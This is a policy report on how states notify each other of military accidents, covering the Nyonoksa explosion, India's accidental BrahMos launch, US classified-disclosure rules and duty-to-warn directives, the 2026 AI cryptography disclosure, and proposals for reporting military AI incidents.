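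On August 26 Roshydromet published the missing evidence of a nuclear reaction. Its samples contained short-lived isotopes of barium, strontium and lanthanum, according to 7x7's *Roshydromet named the reason for the increase in the background radiation* (2019). These isotopes are fragments of split atoms. One of them, barium-139, loses half its atoms every 83 minutes, so a reaction must have been under way within hours of the sampling. An isotope battery would not produce this mixture. The conclusion of the Vienna analysis changed the same day.

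The isotopes did not show which weapon was involved, but American officials suspected the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that President Vladimir Putin had announced in 2018. The public evidence was indirect and included a satellite image of what looked like a Burevestnik launcher at the site. In October 2019 an American diplomat told a UN committee that the reaction had occurred while Russians were recovering a missile from the seabed after an earlier failed test. Russia has not published an account detailed enough to check this claim.

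The data cut-off, which may have been deliberate, delayed the main finding by less than three weeks before a Russian agency released it. Foreign experts could reach a conclusion because a reactor leaves traces in the air, but a faulty targeting model would not.

### Whether Russia had to give notice

If Rosatom's description was complete, Article 1 did not apply, and the accident would fall under the voluntary clause. The convention's list covers isotope power sources only in "space objects", and powering a missile is not obviously a medical, industrial, farming or research use.

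If the device was a reactor, it was on the list, even inside a missile. Russia would then have had to give notice if the release might have mattered to another country's safety. The evidence suggests that the release did not meet this condition. Norway's radiation authority found traces of radioactive iodine near the Russian border in the following days, but the amount was harmless and the authority finds similar traces several times a year. Accidents that do not meet the condition also fall under the voluntary clause, so Russia probably had no binding duty to give notice, whether or not the device was a reactor.

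The Soviet promise of 1986 was arguably broader. According to the IAEA's record, Moscow was prepared to report any accident that risked a release across a border, with no mention of safety significance. But the record was a summary of a speech made 33 years earlier, and it would be hard to hold Russia to a broader duty because the summary lacked one phrase.

Russia does not seem to have said publicly whether it thought the convention applied. When reporters asked about the stations, Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said he was confident that the responsible agencies were doing their jobs correctly.

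### The Indian missile

On March 9, 2022, a BrahMos cruise missile without a warhead left its launcher at an Indian Air Force base near Sirsa, in northern India. It flew for about seven minutes and hit the boundary wall of a small house in Mian Channu, Pakistan, according to The Quint's *BrahMos 'Misfire'*. It had traveled about 78 miles beyond the border. Nobody was hurt.

The times in the first two rows below come from Pakistan's military.

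| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 9, 6:43 p.m. | Pakistani air-defense staff detect a fast object over India |
| March 9, 6:50 p.m. | The missile hits the ground in Mian Channu |
| March 10 | A Pakistani military spokesman announces the intrusion and demands an explanation |
| March 11 | India's Defense Ministry admits that it fired the missile by accident |
| March 12 | Pakistan calls for a joint investigation |
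| August 23 | India's air force announces the dismissal of three officers |

India called the event "deeply regrettable" and blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). The ministry ordered a high-level inquiry.

It is unclear whether India used the hotline between the two armies' directors general of military operations, which exists for this kind of problem. Pakistan complained that India had failed to inform it immediately. Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that India had not used the line. It also reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile in return, but held back because something seemed wrong with the Indian launch. Neither government appears to have confirmed that account. Pakistan publicly demanded an explanation the next day, which suggests that India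 had not called on the evening of the launch.

In August the air force said the inquiry had found that three officers deviated from standard operating procedures, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022), so the first explanation was wrong or at least incomplete. American officers making a first report on a nuclear accident have had to leave out speculation about the cause. This case is a good argument for that rule, because India would not have needed to change its story if it had said only that the launch was accidental.

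Dawn's *India sacks 3 for accidentally launching missile into Pakistan in March* reports that Pakistan had asked India what safety mechanisms it used to prevent accidental launches. India's finding that officers broke the rules did not explain how the launcher could still fire when they did. Pakistan rejected the findings as inadequate and repeated its call for a joint investigation, which India never accepted.

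Secrecy also affected how the officers were disciplined. The Quint objected that an inquiry can assign blame but only a court-martial can sentence an officer. When one of the three officers challenged his dismissal, the government told the Delhi High Court that a trial would have been impractical because the evidence about the missile firing was so sensitive. That reason is plausible, but avoiding a trial also spared the air force from having its safety procedures examined in court.

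### Two agreements that did not fit

India and Pakistan had agreements on nuclear accidents and missile tests, and both governments had written them narrowly.

The *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons*, signed in February 2007 and published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires each side to notify the other immediately of an "accident relating to nuclear weapons" that could cause harmful fallout on both sides or start a nuclear war between them. This is broader than the 1971 threshold in one respect, because a bomb that burned near the border and spread plutonium would count even without a risk of war. A second paragraph limits the duty to accidents that may spread significant radiation across the border or "have security implication for the other Party".

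The Indian missile that landed 78 miles inside Pakistan clearly had security implications. But it was not carrying a nuclear weapon, and the treaty's opening condition requires that one be involved in some way. Pakistan could argue that the BrahMos, which press reports often describe as nuclear-capable, is related to nuclear weapons whether or not it is armed. People watching it on radar could not have known that it had no warhead. This is a sensible policy argument, but it stretches the wording of the treaty.

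The 2007 agreement may also have expired. It lasts five years at a time, and one term ended on February 20, 2017, according to the Indian High Commission in Islamabad. *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (2017), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, confirms that the two governments then extended it to 2022. That term would have run out 17 days before the launch, and it is unclear whether they had renewed the agreement by then.

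The 2005 agreement applies even less to India's accidental launch of a BrahMos cruise missile in 2022. The *Agreement on Pre-Notification of Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles*, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires at least three days' notice before the start of a five-day launch window. It covers only surface-to-surface ballistic missiles, and only tests that a government "intends to undertake".

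In a planned test, a ballistic missile's path must stay at least 40 kilometers from the border, and the planned impact area must be at least 75 kilometers away. These rules keep the missile well clear of the border if it goes where its operators expect.

The two governments deliberately left out cruise missiles. Pakistan had tested its first one less than two months before the signing. A Pakistani embassy official told Arms Control Today that the agreement's limits reflected reservations on both sides, and that the governments hoped to move gradually toward more comprehensive commitments. More than 16 years later, the agreement still did not cover cruise missiles.

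An older agreement, from 1991, provides for a prompt investigation of any inadvertent airspace violation, with the results sent to the other country's air force through diplomatic channels. It was written with military aircraft in mind, and it is debatable whether it covers missiles. Even if it does, the results would arrive far too late to help anyone decide whether an attack was under way.

Even the broader convention that India wanted in 1986 would not have applied to the 2022 accident, because the missile released no radiation. Nor would it apply to a stray AI-guided drone with conventional weapons. All these agreements define an accident by the material or type of vehicle involved, but an officer who sees a missile or drone on radar mainly needs to know whether someone sent it deliberately.

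### Whether the gaps mattered

India and Pakistan arguably managed without a treaty. India admitted fault to a nuclear-armed rival in two days, ordered an inquiry and punished those it held responsible. Pakistan did not fire back (Kimball, 2022, *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*). Both governments handled the accident calmly, according to The News International's *Indian Air Force fires 3 officers for firing missiles into Pakistan*. India was impressively candid compared with the United States after the Minab strike.

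India admitted the accident the day after Pakistan announced the intrusion, when Pakistan already had the wreckage. The admission is therefore weak evidence that India would have reported an accident Pakistan had missed. Russia said much less about the 2019 accident at Nyonoksa, where no foreign government had wreckage to show.

The admission also came too late to have prevented a war. The dangerous period was the seven minutes of flight and perhaps the hour after it, when Pakistani officers had to judge the launch on their own. They judged it well, but they also had some luck, because the missile hit a wall rather than an airliner or an apartment building, and the border had been fairly quiet since a ceasefire in early 2021. In May 2025, during a four-day conflict, India fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases. If the accidental launch had happened that week, Pakistan would have had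 little reason to wait for an explanation.

A requirement to notify would mainly have helped the officer on duty. Without a rule, that officer has to ask superiors for permission to tell a rival about an embarrassing mistake, and they may want to establish the facts first. If a rule required a call for any unplanned launch toward the border, whatever the missile carried, the officer could call while the missile was still in the air. The requirement would not have guaranteed a call, since India could have used the hotline without it.

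## How classified warnings reach foreign governments

An American officer needs permission to tell another country about a failure in a secret program, because giving classified information to a foreign government without authority can be a crime. Agencies grant such permission every day to share intelligence with allies. They have also warned Iran and Russia about terrorist attacks, so the rules leave some room for warning a rival in time to save lives.

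### Who owns the information and who may release it

The United States has one set of rules for sharing intelligence with foreign governments and another for sharing military information. The main rule for intelligence is Intelligence Community Directive 403, an Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) policy that took effect in March 2013. Military information falls under the National Disclosure Policy. Only officials who need the full policy for their work receive it, but the Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992) explains how the Pentagon applies it.

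Under both sets of rules, the decision normally belongs to the *originator*, the organization that produced the information. If a secret drone strays off course, the originator is probably the service that flies it. If a language model garbles an intercepted phone call, it is probably the agency that intercepted the call. A targeting tool that combines radar data with intercepts may need approval under both sets.

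ODNI's *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* (Directive 403) authorizes agency heads, a senior disclosure official in each agency, and the officers that official appoints to approve disclosures. They must all be government officials, so a contractor's engineer who finds a dangerous fault cannot approve a warning to an allied air force that uses the same model. An agency should normally answer a routine request within seven working days, and it must justify a refusal in writing. The director of national intelligence settles disputes.

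An authorized Pentagon official may release information from their own part of the department, up to the classification level that the policy allows for the receiving country. Officials must not hint to a foreign government that information will be available until someone has authorized the offer. They need consent to share information that came from another agency or government, and usually to share information that a company owns. The company that built a faulty model could therefore object to sharing how the model works, though probably not to a plain description of what the model did.

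### Benefit, protection and damage

The Pentagon may release classified military information only if the release meets all five of these criteria:

1. It is consistent with American foreign policy toward the recipient.
2. It is consistent with American military and security objectives, including the risk if the information leaks.
3. The recipient will protect the information about as well as the United States does.
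4. The United States will gain at least as much as the information is worth.
5. The release is limited to what its purpose requires.

The safety of the other country's people is not a criterion. Officials could count it indirectly, but they would have to argue that an alliance benefits if its pilots stay alive.

One rule on arms sales could prevent an ally from learning about a safety problem before it buys a system. Officials must withhold specific information about a system's vulnerability to countermeasures (the ways an enemy could jam or fool it) until the sale is complete. A government considering an AI-enabled air-defense system might learn what can fool its software only after signing the contract.

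The intelligence rules are similar but a little more flexible. A release must bring an identifiable benefit to the United States, and the recipient must be likely to protect the information and unlikely to use it against American interests. In exceptional cases, an agency may give intelligence to a government with inadequate safeguards if the benefit outweighs the damage a leak would probably cause.

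ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* generally rules out giving a country intelligence about itself, unless the two governments produced it together or the benefit to the United States is "clear and overriding". The director of national intelligence has to approve any exception. The rule would cover a report that a targeting tool had mistaken a hospital in the recipient's country for a barracks, even though that country would have the most reason to want the report.

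### Markings and tear lines

Officials record decisions about foreign release as markings on the document. ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls* explains these markings. NOFORN forbids release to any foreign government without the originator's consent. REL TO is followed by a list of countries that may receive a copy, and DISPLAY ONLY by a list of countries that may view the document but not keep a copy. RELIDO leaves the release decision to a disclosure officer. A document takes the most restrictive marking of any of its parts, so one NOFORN paragraph about a radar makes the whole incident report NOFORN until someone removes that paragraph.

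A *tear line* makes the removal easier. It is the point in a classified report below which a less sensitive version begins, and officials also use the term for that version. Suppose an air-defense battery's software labels descending friendly jets as missiles. Above the tear line, the report might give the radar settings, model version and battery position. Below it, allied pilots might read only that they should not descend toward a certain base until further notice.

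The shorter version may leave out the cause, but ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination* requires its facts and judgments to be consistent with the full report. The story that the bomber at Thule had merely been "diverted" there would not have met that requirement.

Agencies normally have to include tear lines in reports that contain threat information. If a report lacks one, another agency can ask for it and should get an answer within seven days, or within 24 hours if the request is urgent. A request is urgent only if it involves an immediate threat to Americans or to the United States, so a request about a threat to an ally's pilots might take the full seven days.

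Of existing rules, the same directive may come closest to requiring agencies to tell a foreign government about an AI error. Agencies must give recipients of a tear line timely updates about its context and the credibility of its source. If an American agency sent a partner country's police a tear line containing an AI summary that attributed a bomb threat to the wrong caller, the agency would arguably have to send a correction. The agency would not have to disclose that software made the mistake.

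Nuclear weapons information has stricter rules. *Restricted Data* includes weapon design, and *Formerly Restricted Data* mostly concerns how the armed forces deploy and use the weapons. Officials can share either kind only under an agreement for cooperation that meets the requirements of the Atomic Energy Act. Britain has had one covering weapons since 1958. The emergency rules for intelligence don't apply to these data, so a notice to Moscow under the 1971 accidents agreement would have to describe the danger without disclosing either kind.

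### Whether an AI incident report could go to an ally or a rival

An AI incident report could lawfully go to an ally, and in narrow circumstances to a rival.

| Recipient | If an intelligence agency owns the report | If the Pentagon owns the report |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | The agency's disclosure officials, or the director of national intelligence if the topic is new to the sharing arrangement | The part of the department that produced it, within the limits for that country |
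| Rival | The agency head in an emergency; otherwise, most likely, the director of national intelligence after consulting the White House | The defense secretary, the deputy secretary or an interagency committee, as an exception to policy |

Delay could be the main obstacle to warning an ally. Agencies share most intelligence under standing arrangements that list permitted topics. Adding a topic or a country requires the director's approval and a State Department foreign policy review, according to ODNI's *Procedures for Foreign Disclosure and Release Requiring Interagency Coordination*. If an arrangement does not cover AI incidents, the first warning might have to go through that process. The director can also authorize releases in response to a particular event, which would be quicker.

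A rival government would almost certainly fail the protection test, so the Pentagon would need an exception. The president can also personally decide to share classified information. In May 2017, President Donald Trump told Russia's foreign minister about an Islamic State plot to hide bombs in laptops, using intelligence that reportedly came from Israel.

ODNI's *Criteria and Conditions for Emergency Foreign Disclosure and Release* lets an agency head or designee give intelligence to governments that could not normally receive it. A threat to life or to the American homeland must be imminent, and the normal process must be too slow. The agency shares only the minimum necessary and reports the release to the originator afterward, within 24 hours if possible and 30 days at most.

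A stray drone minutes away from a foreign city is a threat to life, but the guidance applies only to intelligence, and its examples mention American, allied and friendly lives, not a rival's. *Executive Order 13526*, the general order on classification, has a similar emergency clause that is not limited to intelligence. It would probably be a better basis for a warning about a military drone.

The simplest legal route is to declassify only the facts the other government needs. If a drone malfunctions, for example, a rival needs to know that it has malfunctioned, where it is heading and that nobody sent it there. An official with the right authority could declassify those facts without releasing the incident report. Declassifying them is harder if the drone belongs to an unacknowledged program, whose existence is secret.

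These rules may change. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still includes the directives on disclosure and tear lines, but it has a notice that the intelligence agencies' policies are under review.

### The duty to warn

American intelligence agencies already have a duty to warn people that others are about to attack them. The duty goes back at least several decades in principle, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015). James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, formalized it in July 2015 as Intelligence Community Directive 191.

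ODNI's *Duty to Warn* requires intelligence agencies to warn of an impending threat of intentional killing, serious injury or kidnapping when they have "credible and specific" information about it. The warning must go to the intended victims or to those responsible for protecting them, who may be a foreign government. The victims don't have to be American, and the threat can be to a place, such as a concert hall.

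An agency can waive the duty on several grounds:

- The victim or the victim's protectors already know about the threat.
- The victim is in danger only because of taking part in an insurgency or other armed conflict.
- There is good reason to believe that the victim commits or directly supports terrorism, carries out assassinations, traffics drugs or takes part in violent crime.
- A warning would unduly endanger American personnel, sources, methods or operations.
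- The information came from a foreign partner, and a warning would unduly endanger that partner's people, sources or operations.
- There is no reasonable way to deliver a warning.

One senior officer confirms that the information is good enough for a meaningful warning, and another should decide on any waiver. If the officers are unsure whether a threat meets the standard and no ground for waiver applies, they should warn. The agency must record its decision whether or not it warns.

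Where possible, the agency writes an unclassified version of the warning, called a tear line, that omits anything that would reveal how it learned of the threat. An officer can deliver the message in person or, if nothing else would protect American operations, anonymously. If an attack is too close to allow time for consultation, the agency can warn first and notify the others involved within five days.

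Outsiders can do little to check whether agencies obey the directive. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul in October 2018, two press freedom groups sued for records of whether American agencies had tried to warn him. The Knight Institute's *The Intelligence Agencies' "Duty to Warn"* collects the results, including about 20 documents on the directive. The agencies refused to confirm or deny having records of a threat to Khashoggi, and a federal appeals court upheld that refusal in 2021.

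The directive would rarely apply to an AI incident because it concerns threats "directed at" people, and an accident isn't directed at anyone. An agency that learned of a foreign plot to crash a drone into a stadium would have to consider warning the stadium. But if an American drone were heading there because its navigation had failed, the directive would probably impose no such duty.

### Iran and the Kerman bombing

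On January 3, 2024, two suicide bombers killed more than 90 people in Kerman, Iran. The victims were in a crowd commemorating General Qassem Soleimani, whom an American drone strike had killed exactly four years earlier. The Islamic State claimed responsibility.

Three weeks later, The Wall Street Journal reported that the United States had privately warned Iran before the attack. An American official confirmed this and cited the duty to warn. The Journal's sources said the warning was specific enough about the location, and early enough, that it might have helped Iran prevent the bombing or reduce deaths. The officials did not reveal which channel they used. The two countries have had no diplomatic relations since 1980 and usually pass messages through third countries.

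The waiver for terrorists and their supporters would have fit poorly, because most of the crowd were ordinary mourners. Some agencies might still have looked to it for a reason to stay silent, since Soleimani had commanded a force that Washington considers a terrorist organization and some of its members were likely to attend.

Iran did not reply to the warning, according to one American official. On the day of the bombing, an aide to Iran's president publicly blamed the United States and Israel. No public evidence shows that the attack succeeded because Iran distrusted the warning. Iranian officials may have believed it and failed to find the bombers. But an Iranian security officer might have hesitated to act on it, because that would have meant disrupting a ceremony for a national hero on the advice of the government that had killed him, without knowing the source of its information.

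### Russia and the Moscow concert hall

The American warning to Russia in March 2024 is better documented because part of it was public. On March 7, the US embassy in Moscow announced that extremists had "imminent plans" to attack large gatherings, including concerts, and advised Americans to avoid crowds for 48 hours. The United States also warned the Russian authorities privately. The Washington Post later reported that American officials had named Crocus City Hall, a concert hall on the edge of Moscow, as a possible target.

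On March 19 President Vladimir Putin told the leaders of Russia's security service, the FSB, that the Western warnings were provocative and resembled blackmail. Three days later, gunmen from a branch of the Islamic State killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall. The head of the FSB acknowledged the warning but called it general, and the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service said it was too general to identify the attackers.

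The American and Russian accounts are compatible if the message named the hall but not the gunmen. The New York Times reported that American officials shared no more than they thought necessary because they feared Russia would discover their sources. They therefore left out details that might have made the warning more convincing. Putin, in turn, distrusted the United States, which was arming Ukraine, and treated the warning as an attempt to frighten Russians.

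Distrust is one possible explanation, but Russian officers could also reasonably have concluded that the danger was over. On the day of the embassy's alert, the FSB announced that it had stopped an Islamic State cell from attacking a synagogue in Moscow. The 48 hours covered by the alert then passed without an attack on a concert, and the gunmen struck 15 days after the alert.

Earlier American warnings to Russia had worked. In December 2017 Putin called Trump to thank him for CIA information that had helped the FSB arrest people planning an attack in St. Petersburg, and two years later he thanked Trump for another tip. Relations were already poor, though much better than in 2024. Rivals can evidently use each other's warnings if the details are good enough to lead to an arrest.

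### The cryptography warning of December 2026

While testing unreleased models in recent months, researchers at two AI companies separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their findings led to a different kind of classified warning. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

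These were research findings rather than failures in a secret program, so they do not count as AI incidents as defined here. The models helped uncover weaknesses that had always existed in the underlying mathematics. The case still shows how governments handle a dangerous technical fact that allies and the public also need to know about.

The US government made the first public statement on December 2, when ONCD, CISA, and the National Security Agency (NSA), three agencies that work on cybersecurity, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. On the same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to *post-quantum* cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers (Matishak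 and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

Britain learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). On December 3, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. He would not name the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. It is not publicly known whether Britain received the full mathematics or only a summary, or which other allies the United States briefed.

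The public warning did not say that the discovery concerned algorithms other than the new post-quantum standards, though that would have been safe to include. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published separate research on a theoretical attack against those standards. Readers could not tell whether the government was warning about that research, in which case its advice to adopt the new standards would have looked odd. Whitehouse supplied the missing fact, and the companies later confirmed that the new standards were unaffected. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that specialists had to calm people down in the meantime.

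In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) criticizes the government for not revealing which encryption is weak. He argues that it should brief cryptographers and let them talk, and that NIST, the civilian standards agency, should speak for the government instead of the NSA. Using NIST makes sense because the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it may benefit from keeping a weakness secret. Naming the weak algorithms is riskier. It would help companies decide what to replace first, but it would also show hostile researchers where to look, and even the vague announcement revealed that there was something to find.

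The companies' openness with the government may also have led to restrictions on their work. Soghoian, citing Reuters, writes that the NSA has since halted their AI cryptography research. The agency is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work in the field, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Such controls might be justified, but a company that expects them may take longer to report its next discovery.

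### Warning of an attack and admitting a fault

Governments usually find it easier to warn of someone else's attack than to admit their own mistake. When American agencies gave warnings before the Kerman and Moscow attacks, they risked exposing their sources, but nobody could blame the United States for the plots. American officials confirmed the Kerman warning within three weeks and presented it as an effort to save innocent lives. Nearly nine months after the strike on the school in Minab, they had released no findings. Disclosure was also relatively easy in the cryptography case, because the companies could announce a discovery instead of a failure.

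An admission may expose a weapon's weaknesses, lead to claims for compensation and end careers. The officials who decide whether to send it may include those responsible for the accident. Under Directive 191, by contrast, the officers who review a threat normally have no personal stake in keeping it secret.

Putin could dismiss the American warning as manipulation partly because Washington had so little to lose by sending it. But a government that admits losing control of a weapon embarrasses itself, which gives the other side some reason to believe the admission. That reason is weaker while the weapon is still in the air, because a deliberate attacker could send the same message.

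The two kinds of warning also involve different secrets. The details that would have made the Moscow warning more convincing could have exposed an informant or an intercepted conversation. The most useful details about a stray drone are its position, its course and whether it is armed. The rival's radar may already show the first two, and the government that launched the drone can disclose all three without explaining why its software failed.

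## Proposals for reporting military AI incidents between states

No treaty yet specifically requires states to tell each other when their military AI fails. Newer AI laws exclude defense, and the international declarations on military AI are voluntary. A few older agreements would cover some AI incidents because they apply to military accidents whatever the cause. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have not published a definition of an incident.

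### AI laws and the defense exemption

Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened, so a company may have to explain a failure to a foreign government. But Article 2 exempts AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever uses it.

Because of the word "exclusively", the law still covers civilian uses of a product that also has military uses. If a company sold similar software to hospitals and to an air force, it might have to report a serious failure in a hospital but not one in a cockpit. An allied air force could learn from the hospital report about a fault that both versions share, but only after the fault had harmed a civilian.

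The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a human rights treaty that opened for signature in 2024, excludes "matters relating to national defence" from its scope under Article 3. Governments also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, provided those activities respect international law. A government could choose to apply the convention to an intelligence agency's language model, but the convention does not cover an army's targeting tool.

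California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 has no general exemption for defense. It requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, which, as written, could cover an incident on a classified network.

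A report from such a network is unlikely, however. The law's definition of catastrophic risk, which some of the other kinds of incident depend on, excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and a contract for classified work normally forbids the company from telling state officials anything secret. The company may not even know about the failure. If a report did reach California's emergency office, nobody would have to send it abroad.

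### Declarations, summits and the United Nations

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It calls on governments to build systems that can detect unintended consequences and that people can switch off. It also calls for methods and documentation that are "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel", meaning each country's own staff. Endorsing governments also agree to publish appropriate information about how they carry out the declaration, but they could meet this commitment by publishing a summary of their testing policy, without disclosing any accidents.

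The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) took place in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The United States and China both backed the first summit's call to action, but neither endorsed the third summit's text. That text, published by Spain's Foreign Ministry, is meant to "complement and reinforce parallel initiatives". It takes note of recent UN work and a report by an expert commission. In diplomatic language, taking note of a document means acknowledging it without accepting its recommendations.

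The expert commission, GC REAIM, was a Dutch initiative that began at the first summit. Its report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), offers strategic guidance on the risks, opportunities and governance of military AI. As the title suggests, it aims to build responsibility into a system from the start. A government that did so would probably have fewer incidents to report and better logs of those that occurred. But the guidance is not binding, so another country could not use it to demand an explanation of an incident.

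The UN General Assembly has adopted two resolutions on military AI, numbered 79/239 and 80/58. They led to the secretary-general's first report on the subject in 2025 and an agreement to hold informal exchanges in 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Both resolutions are recommendations, and neither obliges states to notify anyone of an incident. A separate group of government experts in Geneva is discussing lethal autonomous weapons, and its main dispute is over which weapons to prohibit or restrict.

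### Older agreements that could apply

A naval mine explodes without anyone choosing the target at that moment, which makes it a distant forerunner of today's autonomous weapons. Under a Hague convention of 1907, a country at war that can no longer keep watch over its contact mines must notify shipowners and other governments of the danger zones. This duty applies even if nobody has been hurt, and the notice gives a location without revealing how the mines work. But the convention covers only mines that explode on contact, and the warning can wait until "military exigencies permit".

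The broadest existing commitment is in the Vienna Document, a set of military confidence-building measures that members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe last revised in 2011. The members, who include the United States and Russia, promised to cooperate by "reporting and clarifying hazardous incidents of a military nature". Each member names a contact point. The country whose forces were involved in an incident should quickly give the others the information it has, and a country affected by the incident may ask questions and should get a prompt answer.

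That commitment applies to any type of weapon and any cause of accident, so it would cover an AI-guided Polish drone that strayed into Belarus. It is politically but not legally binding, and it applies only in Europe and Central Asia. Russia has largely stopped applying the document since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. China, India and Pakistan are not members of the organization.

### The Incidents at Sea model

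In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft often harassed each other at sea and sometimes collided. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It forbids crews from simulating attacks, for example by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. It also requires several days' public warning of activities that would endanger ships or aircraft.

The agreement also requires the two navies to exchange "appropriate information" about collisions, incidents that cause damage and "other incidents at sea" between them, so a near miss can count. They send this information through the naval attachés in each other's capitals and meet once a year to review how the agreement is working. Officers from the two navies could therefore settle complaints, including those about reckless captains, without involving heads of government.

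Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an equivalent for AI in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Scharre had earlier led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Their international autonomous incidents agreement would set rules for how drones and uncrewed ships behave near another country's forces.

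They also looked to prize law, which for centuries governed how warships and licensed private raiders could treat other ships in wartime. A captain far from home had to act without orders, much as a drone does when it loses contact with its base. The rules specified which ships a captain could attack, how ships had to identify themselves and how to provide for a captured crew.

According to Horowitz and Scharre, the ideal rule is one that a country would hurt itself by breaking. One of their examples is the ban on refusing to take prisoners, since an army that breaks it gives enemy soldiers a reason to fight to the end. If countries could not agree on common rules, one could still declare its own. It might announce a "shoot-second" posture, in which an autonomous ship fires only if somebody fires at it. If every navy followed this posture, no autonomous ship would fire first. Countries could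 also mark autonomous vehicles with paint, lights or radio signals, and keep them out of agreed areas such as a demilitarized zone.

Under Horowitz and Scharre's proposal, governments would share information about planned deployments in disputed areas, and their armed forces would consult each other when questions arose, possibly by hotline during an incident. They prefer private contacts between armed forces for some of this work, because officers can speak more freely when they aren't also addressing the public at home. The proposal does not specify what a message about a malfunction should contain.

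Suppose a navy sends an AI-piloted patrol boat into disputed waters after telling another navy that the boat always gives way to crewed ships. The boat then turns toward one of the other navy's frigates. The frigate's captain can see that the boat is breaking its declared rule and can call to ask whether something has gone wrong. Without the declaration, the captain would not know how the boat normally behaves. Both navies can see what triggers the call, a large improvement on the 1971 nuclear accidents agreement, under which the country that had the accident usually has to decide alone whether it was serious enough to report.

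An incidents agreement would work only for machines that other countries can observe. It would help in some of the most dangerous encounters between armed forces but would miss many of the failures that secret programs are likely to have. For example, foreign forces would not see the error if a secret targeting tool labeled a hospital as a barracks, or if a language model's intelligence summary included a nonexistent threat.

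History also gives reasons for caution. Before the First World War, prize law required a warship to stop a merchant ship and provide for its crew before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this became an easy target, so commanders stopped obeying the law, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare. In 1998 and 2014, the United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air, but Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that incidents continued. They were somewhat encouraged by a 2020 article by Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, who favored similar measures and mentioned military AI as one subject for them.

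Few people have worked out the details. The charity Founders Pledge gave the think tank $100,000 to study whether the agreement was feasible, and a workshop for governments, armed forces and AI companies followed. According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, one participant thought the group had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for autonomous systems that day than people had spent in total before then.

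### UNIDIR and voluntary reporting

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has done much of the preparatory work on *confidence-building measures*, steps such as notices and hotlines that make states less likely to misread each other. Puscas (2023), in *AI and International Security*, linked these measures to an analysis of the risks they would have to reduce. In 2025, UNIDIR published a road map for policymakers, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications*, and held five regional consultations on military AI. Afina (2026) drew on all five in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*. The consultations are useful because a scheme negotiated only by the largest military powers could ignore smaller countries whose territory a stray drone might cross.

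These studies prepare for negotiations and do not oblige anyone to send a notice. *Trust by Design?*, a policy brief from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, calls for voluntary transparency and reporting mechanisms on military AI, along with regional strategies for reducing risk. Governments could agree to a voluntary system quickly, but the experience with nuclear accidents is discouraging. Russia's voluntary promise of 1986 did little for its neighbors when a secret weapon exploded in 2019.

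### Talks between the United States and China

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI at their San Francisco meeting in November 2023, according to Fudan University. The first session was in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the session a mismatch, because the US sent technical experts to discuss military uses of AI while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

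Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists the science ministry and the internet regulator among the other Chinese agencies that took part. All the agencies it names are civilian. If a Chinese military drone went astray, their officials would have to get the facts from the armed forces before they could tell Washington anything.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, this was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries ahead of the new round of talks in 2026.

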